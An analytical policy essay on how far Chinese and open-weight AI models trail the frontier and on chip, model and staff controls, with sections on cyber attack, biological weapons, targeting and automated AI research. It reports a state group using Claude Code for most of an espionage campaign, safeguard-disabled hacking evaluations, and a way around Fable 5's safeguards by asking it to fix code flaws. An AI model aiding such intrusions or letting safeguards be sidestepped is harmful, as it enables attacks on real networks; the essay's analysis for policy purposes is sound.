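| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months | | 6.5 months | About 8 months |

One index showed DeepSeek rapidly catching up, while another showed it falling behind. scaling01 points out that tests of AI agents and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. That could make it the better index for a government that wants to automate office work, but it doesn't cover most of the capabilities that nonproliferation is meant to restrict.

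News reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found a gap of 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent.

The percentage gap between the leader's and follower's scores can shrink even if the lag in months doesn't. Suppose the leader's score on a test rises from 80 to 98 in a year, while the follower's rises from 72 to 95. The gap falls from 10 percent to 3 percent, mainly because neither model can score more than 100. The follower may still need as many months as before to match the leader.

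Extending a trend can also be misleading. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post, fitted a straight line to the lags on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that they would reach zero around December 3, 2026. That date has passed, and the best open models are still some months behind.

### Public tests and unreleased models

Developers can improve their scores on a public test without making the model much better at anything else. The test questions may end up in the training data, or a developer may keep adjusting the model until its score goes up. Both are harder with a held-out test, whose questions are private.

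*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on eight private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. The comparison uses only about 110 scores, but the difference is large. Epoch AI also thinks that tuning to public tests makes its own estimate of the lag too low. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the private-test result.

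Lags also look shorter than they are when the leaders have better unreleased models. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees could use a model called Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026. Some models never come out, for safety or commercial reasons. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so one can't just add six weeks to every estimate.

A follower may also need longer to reach today's frontier than its measured lag, which is how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index and that Chinese models were on course to reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview launched. The same trend lines put China only six months behind in July 2026. The wait is longer partly because Mythos Preview was well ahead of other American models when it came out. On their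 own trends, the fastest-improving Chinese companies would reach that score by the end of 2026.

Opinions differ on where the lag is heading. In late November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and the crackdown on distillation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Their developers need enough revenue to pay for the next model, and closed developers may be able to train directly on feedback from their users.

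The best Chinese and open models probably trail the frontier by six to ten months in general ability, after allowing for the bias of public tests. The lag has varied since 2023 but hasn't grown steadily, contrary to what McGuire's argument would suggest. However, China has several well-funded developers and far more chips than other followers. A state trying to train its own model on a small budget would have to wait much longer.

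### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the leaders' advantage

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what happens as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of calculations the money buys, and f_a is the performance the developer's algorithms get from those calculations. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

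Either improvement reduces the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. It also lets every developer train a better model on the same budget. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first, and by the time smaller developers reach it, the biggest spenders have better models.

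Followers would stay the same number of years behind if everyone's budget stayed the same and everyone had the same algorithms. But leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which tends to lengthen the lag. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders also keep some of their improvements secret, which tends to lengthen the lag further.

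Followers can catch up completely on tasks where further improvement is useless. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model gains almost nothing. But a direct contest may have no such ceiling. If two states are attacking and defending the same networks, even a small lead could be valuable.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the "critical period" as the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and the point when many others can reproduce it. They expect this period to be short even if the leader never shares its model.

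### How long a follower has to wait

A simple formula gives a rough length for this period. Suppose a training run costs C today, a follower can spend B, and the cost of reaching the same performance falls by a factor of k every year. After t years, the run costs C/k^t. The follower can afford it once this is equal to B, which gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

If the run costs $1 billion and the follower has $20 million, costs have to fall by a factor of 50. If they fall by a factor of 3 each year, k is 3, and the wait is ln(50)/ln(3), or about 3.6 years. Doubling the budget to $40 million shortens the wait by only ln(2)/ln(3) of a year, or about seven and a half months.

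The real value of k is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They also note that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier, a fall of about 3.2 times a year.

Epoch AI's data allow a more recent estimate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released two years later, took about 2.3 × 10^24, a ninth as many, yet scored almost five points higher on the capability index. The computing needed to match GPT-4's performance therefore fell by at least a factor of 3 a year. Calculations also got cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a study which found that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between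 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. If that pace has continued, multiplying the two factors gives a k of about 4.3.

| Basis for k | k | Wait for a $1 billion run on a $20 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 3.0 | 3.6 years |
| GPT-3's performance, 2020 to 2022 | 3.2 | 3.4 years |
| Image classification, 2017 to 2021 | 3.8 | 3.0 years |
| GPT-4's performance, 2023 to 2025, with cheaper chips | 4.3 | 2.7 years |

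The estimates are fairly close, but comparing pairs of models is a crude method. xAI's Grok 4 may have used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored it less than seven months later. That gap overstates how fast costs fell, because developers differ a lot in how efficiently they train. Epoch AI also calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. These calculations leave out experiments, salaries and the cost of any larger model that helped to train a smaller one, so a government with $20 million to cover everything would have to wait longer than the table suggests.

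If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will be about 38 points higher in 2.7 years, when the follower would have a model as good as today's best. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the original GPT-4 and Anthropic's Fable 5, so the follower's model would be about as outdated then as GPT-4 is now.

China's measured lag is much shorter than the formula would predict. If the budgets for its largest training runs were a seventh of American ones, in line with its total compute, its lag would be 16 months at a k of 4.3 and 21 months at a k of 3. Chinese developers may be putting a larger share of their compute into their best models, and they also benefit from published research and distillation.

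As long as costs keep falling, the formula implies that a shortage of money delays a follower but doesn't stop it. The wait becomes endless only if k drops to 1, which means costs have stopped falling. A state that can't buy newer chips loses the benefit of cheaper hardware, but better algorithms still lower its costs. With the most recent estimate, its k would drop from 4.3 to 3.0 and its wait would rise from 2.7 years to 3.5. But it would also need enough chips for the run and skilled people to carry it out. Training those people, or reorganizing an army to use the model, doesn't get three or four times cheaper every year.

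### The cost of using a model

The cost of running a finished model can fall quickly even if training one remains expensive. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were matching the frontier within a year. More recent scores suggest a similar delay. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led a little over a year earlier. The Qwen model's 35 billion weights take up about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

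Users who can afford a small model couldn't necessarily have trained it, and small models may do better on public tests than in real work.

But a state that can download models only has to wait until a developer publishes one that is good enough, which currently takes months. If developers stopped publishing their best models, that state would face the much longer waits in the formula.

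## How the limit differs between kinds of dangerous capability

The advocates of the four limits tend to have different capabilities in mind. McGuire and Heim mostly discuss training the best models, while Ding discusses armies and whole economies. They could all be right about the capabilities they discuss, which would mean that no single factor limits every capability.

Suppose a state has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 that Moonshot announced in October 2026, and has enough chips to run several copies. What else it needs depends on whether it wants to break into networks, make biological weapons, find targets on a battlefield or automate AI research.

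### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The roughly thirty targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

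People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the time in these sequences, below the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. Choosing targets and checking results may explain the difference.

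The model's false results included passwords that didn't work and public information that it presented as important discoveries. Someone on the team had to know enough about hacking to notice these errors.

The group put most of its own engineering into integration. It built servers that connected the model to ordinary security tools, and software that tracked each intrusion over several days. Booz Allen, an American defense contractor that sells cyber services, makes a similar point in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which treats the model, its tools and the surrounding software together as the real source of risk.

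Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now carry out attacks like this. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic also describes the attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated. They still depended on Anthropic for the model, and the company banned their accounts as it found them. A developer can't cut off a group in this way if the group runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

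### What government tests found

Whether a downloaded model would have served the group as well is a question for testing. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, evaluated Kimi K3 together in July 2026. They used two tests:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for partial progress.
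- The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The evaluators also give results for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber attack in June. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) adds the American average on ExploitBench.

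| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in The Last Ones | | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3's single complete intrusion is hard to interpret because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route through it.

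The comparison with American models doesn't account for their safeguards, which the evaluators switched off to measure the models' full ability. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary customer of an American company might get less help with an attack than somebody who downloads K3.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results. This is plausible, because if a model refuses to write attacks, a model trained on its outputs has no attacks to learn from. But Moonshot's next model, released only three months later, was far better at writing attacks.

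In other tests of cyber attack, the best open models were roughly half a year behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it was closer to seven months behind. Open models released during most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

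Open models may be closer to the frontier in general ability than in cyber attack. Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3. But that estimate uses a different index and a different model, so it only weakly suggests that cyber attack capability spreads more slowly than other skills.

Compute is very unlikely to be the bottleneck for a state's hacking team, because the computing for an attack is cheap. AISI calculated that one full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost about $46,000.

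By November 2026 an open model could also attack a widely used browser. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In July, K3 had not gained full control in any of its browser tasks, although those tasks involved a different browser and different starting information.

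### Well-defended networks

Stronger defenses make the newest models more valuable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). As in the earlier tests, no security team was watching and the safeguards were off. A setup error also gave the model a head start.

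If the usual lag holds, an open model should be able to do the same during 2027. AISI warns against relying on this projection, because the lag it measured is weak evidence of whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onward.

Experienced people still matter for avoiding detection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That may not matter to a criminal who wants a quick payment. But a spy agency usually wants to stay inside a network for months, so it needs operators who know how to go unnoticed, at least until models can do this themselves.

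### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing its weights. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to attack software had risen steadily during post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

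Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its new Kimi model to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It may also have been responding to a Chinese government proposal, made a week earlier, for export controls on AI that generates malicious software and on some AI tools for finding flaws.

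Moonshot measured the effect by training one version with the security data and one without. The test asked each version to attack recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per flaw. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the scores of K3 and a DeepSeek model:

| Model | Flaws successfully attacked |
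|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of flaws the model couldn't attack, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it took away only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Attacking software evidently depends mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

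A state with good engineers could probably train the missing skills back in, since it would have the weights. It could also download DeepSeek's model. Removing skills is more of an obstacle to people who can't modify a model.

### Biological weapons

A state that wants biological weapons needs people who can work with living organisms, and a model can't do that work for them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, makes the fullest case that weapons programs depend on such people in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past programs. Organisms are sensitive to small differences in handling, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory often fails in another. Scientists learn to deal with this by working alongside experienced colleagues.

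Her evidence includes the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. It needed several years to produce an anthrax weapon that other Soviet facilities had already developed, even though it had their written procedures and experienced staff.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks organization matters as much as individual skill. Scientists have to share what they learn, but secret programs divide people into groups that can't talk to each other, and fearful managers hide failures. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, which she attributes partly to how the cult was run.

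AI could weaken her argument if models have learned some of this practical knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other research organizations published in 2025, covers problems that come up in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties. A model can therefore provide at least some of what experts learn by experience.

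Knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it, and controlled trials have tested both. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic compared small groups of people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. An earlier RAND trial, using models from 2023, found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI.

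Laboratory results have been much less striking. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with access to the AI models of the time and the other with only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks like those a virologist does. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference of about one person.

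The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain these differences. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out an enormous benefit for beginners using those models, but not a useful one. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025.

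These trials are weak evidence about states, because a state can hire trained biologists instead of relying on beginners. It can also give them a legal-looking laboratory and let them fail for years without worrying about the police. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people. A small group has none of these advantages. Advice from a model could replace the teachers such a group can't find, but it adds less for a state that already has them.

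A model might still save a state's experts time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use the models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and programming. No published trial has measured what experts in a weapons program would gain, and probably none will.

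Compute is a minor obstacle to building specialized biological models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Its drafters evidently thought that a specialized model could be dangerous even when trained with an amount of compute that many countries can afford.

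### Battlefield targeting and autonomous weapons

Targeting depends heavily on data that doesn't come with a downloaded model. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, criticize American policy for concentrating on compute and model weights. They argue that militaries can train narrow models for particular tasks, and that data largely determines what these models can do. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Israel used these systems to help select targets in Gaza, and none of them is a general-purpose model like Claude or Kimi.

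Local data can make a model's reports much more reliable. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. A model recognizes 90 percent of the launchers but also mistakes 5 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. It reports 18 real launchers and 49 false ones, so only 27 percent of its reports are right. If training on images from the same region cuts that 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the model still reports 18 real launchers but only about 5 false ones, and 79 percent of its reports are right.

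An army gets such images by flying aircraft over the region and having analysts label what they see. A state without the aircraft, or without analysts who can recognize a launcher, can't compensate by running a bigger model.

Khlaaf and colleagues also worry that an army could identify people as targets using the personal data in commercial models, which are trained on huge amounts of information about private individuals. They propose keeping personal data out of the training sets. This would protect privacy, but it would probably do less to limit targeting, because an army needs current surveillance to find somebody, and a model trained months ago doesn't contain that person's location today.

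The argument that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do is more convincing for targeting than for AI in general. A specialized image recognition model can be small and need little compute, while developers have repeatedly improved general models by using more compute.

Autonomous weapons depend even less on frontier models. A drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link needs its software on board, and a model that needs more than a dozen data center chips to run won't fit. Ukrainian drones use much smaller models. A state that wants thousands of such drones mainly needs parts, factories, trained crews and footage from real flights.

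Large language models are more useful behind the front line, where staff combine reports from many sources and decide what to strike. Claude has been useful for this work in the American system Maven. To benefit from faster targeting, a state also needs commanders who can authorize strikes quickly and communications that reach the units carrying them out.

Security concerns may keep some armies from using a model they could easily download. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems connected to them, and think armies may have to keep these models separate from those systems. A government that distrusts Chinese models might have to train its own for military use, however good the free ones are.

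### Automated AI research

Compute matters most when a state wants to use AI to improve AI. Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro can already do some of this work. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an internal test in which the model built a simulator of human walking and the software to train and evaluate a controller for it. Over 167 assignments, the model analyzed its results and revised the controller until the simulated person, who at first collapsed within seconds, could walk for 11.2 seconds. When one approach stopped working, the model ran a separate experiment to find out why.

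Moonshot chose this example, and walking simulators are easier to test than new AI models. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) reported a less favorable result in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had given six models eleven tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they couldn't yet replace its staff. Few of these are the skills an AI developer needs most, but the result suggests that people still have to supply some of the judgment.

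Suppose, though, that AI agents could do all of a researcher's work. If 16 chips can handle 100 requests at once, as assumed earlier, 1,000 agents would need only 160 chips. The chip-poor state in the earlier example had 2,000 chips left after serving its everyday users, so it would have 1,840 for experiments, or fewer than two per agent. The chip-rich state had 92,000 left and would have about 92 per agent. Both states could run many AI researchers, but most of those in the chip-poor state would be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

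Moonshot AI's progress shows how much a developer can gain from more chips. The company describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more compute spent on post-training, and credits that compute and improvements to its training software for gains in every field it tested.

The newest models help a state doing AI research more than they help a hacking team with an easy target, because a better model speeds up work on the next one. If AI doubled the leader's pace of research, a follower six months behind would lack advances that would once have taken a year.

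There are signs that progress at the frontier is speeding up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, according to Bogaart and colleagues. AI-assisted research might have contributed to this, but so might extra compute, and the score alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

### The four capabilities compared

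The table rates how much each factor limits a state that already has K3.1 Pro and the chips to run a few copies. The model access column therefore refers to newer or more specialized models. The ratings are judgments, and they would differ for a small group or a state with no model.

| Capability | Compute | Model access | Skilled people | Integration | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
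| Cyber attack | Low: an attempt costs tens of dollars | High for well-defended networks, low for weak ones | Medium: operators have to spot false results and avoid detection | Medium: a small team can build the surrounding software | Fairly firm: several government tests and one detailed real case, but no tests against active defenders |
| Biological weapons | Low: most of the work is in the laboratory | Low to medium: models improve written plans, with little measured effect on laboratory work | High: scientists learn by handling organisms | High: secrecy makes it hard to share skills | Moderate for past programs, weak for current models, and no trials with state scientists |
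| Battlefield targeting and autonomous weapons | Low on board a drone, medium for processing many reports | Low: small specialized models do much of the work | Medium: armies need analysts, crews and engineers | High: sensors, local data, communications and commanders have to work together | Moderate: recent wars provide examples, but few studies separate the factors |
| Automated AI research | High: every idea needs experiments | High: better models speed up the work on their successors | Medium: people still choose what to try | Low: AI developers already work with code and data | Weak: estimates of how well researchers can replace compute conflict, and companies publish little |

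## What denying chips, models and people can achieve

A government can try to slow the spread of AI by withholding chips, models or skilled people. This works only if the other state needs what is withheld and can't get it elsewhere. Denial also can't stop another state from reorganizing its army to integrate AI.

The United States has tried all three kinds of denial and has repeatedly changed its mind about chips and models.

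### Chip controls since 2022

Chip controls are based on the assumption that compute limits the spread of frontier AI capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, has expanded them "in fits and starts," according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Date | Decision |
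|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a license to export advanced chips such as the H100 to China |
| October 2023 | The controls extend to the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Framework extends licensing to the whole world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip |
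| May 2025 | The administration says it won't enforce the Diffusion Framework |
| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad |

Controls work best when they take effect before buyers can stock up and when every important supplier joins in. American controls have often failed on both counts. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that the press reported the plan for memory controls six months before they began, so Huawei had plenty of time to stockpile. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment but still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if they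 left, Chinese engineers would take over the work.

The Diffusion Framework was the most ambitious of these rules. It let eighteen close partners buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries faced caps, which data center operators could exceed if they met conditions such as limiting their use of Chinese equipment. American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Rhodium Group infers that the government wanted other countries to depend on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative.

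The framework put EU members in different tiers even though they share a single market, and many companies and allied governments objected. The Trump administration dropped it shortly before companies had to comply, so nobody knows whether worldwide licensing would have worked. Dropping the framework also left exporters unsure which older rules still applied. In May 2026, BIS (2026) had to clarify that they still needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

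Nvidia has sold China far fewer H200s than critics feared, including McGuire, who had warned about 3 million chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, roughly the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center.

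### The rule on rented chips

The rule of November 19, 2026 cuts off China's remote access to chips abroad, which had probably become its largest source of compute. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it couldn't legally import.

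The new rule requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centers that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a license or face restrictions on future chip supplies. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses now, with an exception for American companies.

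"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of calculation speed. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run 47 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips each. The rule therefore restricts training and large-scale use but would hardly affect a hacking team.

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than a third of their total. To stay below the rule's threshold, they would have to spread this compute over roughly 1,350 separate data centers, and the rule counts linked data centers as one. The rule could therefore reduce China's compute a lot if BIS enforces it and grants few licenses.

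Enforcement has been a weak point, both because smugglers are hard to catch and because the government may have been slow to act. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the Commerce Department started investigating in 2024. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to protect relations with China. BIS acknowledged in a press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

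### What the chip controls have achieved and cost

Chip controls have probably limited the amount of AI China can use more than the quality of its best models. Chinese developers don't have enough chips to serve their customers, but their best models are only about six to ten months behind American ones. The controls can't have set those models back by more than that, unless Chinese developers would otherwise have overtaken American ones.

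American companies bear much of the cost. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the research company SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or canceled after the November rule. Some of that business may just move to other customers, since demand for chips exceeds supply. Honest buyers also face more paperwork. Nvidia plans to make smaller cloud companies verify who uses its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

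### Controls on models

Controls on models are based on the assumption that a state's AI capabilities are limited by its lack of access to a finished model. They work only while no comparable model is available elsewhere and nobody steals the weights.

The Diffusion Framework included the first American export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and exempted open-weight models. BIS never enforced this part either, and formally removed it in November 2026.

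A fixed threshold would have become less useful every year. If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 calculations to train in January 2025 with about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, far below the threshold. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to control the same capability, and the rule would cover many more developers.

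With no general rule in force, the government controlled Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a letter to the company. The letter arrived on June 12, 2026, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government how to get around Fable's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government hasn't published its evidence.

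The order led Anthropic to shut down both models worldwide. It was hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier position that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it hasn't received an export.

On June 26 the government let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. It lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on July 1. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

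The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have delayed other states by much. A permanent ban would have done more, but how much depends on the task. Kimi K3 came out 15 days after Fable returned and was about as good at command-line work, so foreign users would soon have had a good substitute for such work. But K3 was much worse than the leading American models at writing browser attacks, so keeping those models from other states would have preserved a larger advantage there, at least until open models improved. A ban might also have made Fable harder to distill, if the White House is right that Moonshot copied it.

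Foreign defenders lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier models are becoming part of countries' cyber defenses, but add that basic security failures still account for most successful intrusions. If defenders come to rely on the models, a future cutoff could do more damage than this one. A government could reduce the harm by exempting trusted foreign users in advance, but a company would need a reliable way to identify them.

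### Measures against distillation

To prevent distillation, developers can ban suspicious accounts and block access from China, but they first have to distinguish distillers from ordinary customers. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026, the fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

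On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that built their models on "theft." Fedasiuk supports sanctions for large-scale fraud but not a ban on distillation, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A company that uses fake identities and hidden payment routes leaves evidence of fraud even if nobody can prove what it did with the answers.

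Sanctions could cut a Chinese developer off from foreign banks, cloud companies and customers. They would matter less if the developer earned most of its money in China, and they wouldn't remove anything its models had already learned.

### Why published weights escape these controls

License requirements and account bans can't restrict a model that anyone can download. American export rules generally don't cover published information, and most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that don't need the US government's permission to publish. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights, foreign users would switch to Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek.

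A government can still limit how many people use an open model by restricting the chips that run it or the companies that host it.

### Restrictions on people

Restrictions on people are based on the assumption that know-how is the limiting factor. Under American "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rules exempt permanent residents. The June directive applied a similar idea to AI models and barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using models their company had made.

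A broad rule of this kind could badly hurt American developers, because graduates of Chinese universities make up a large share of their top researchers. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but a developer would still lose some of its staff or have to keep them away from its most important work.

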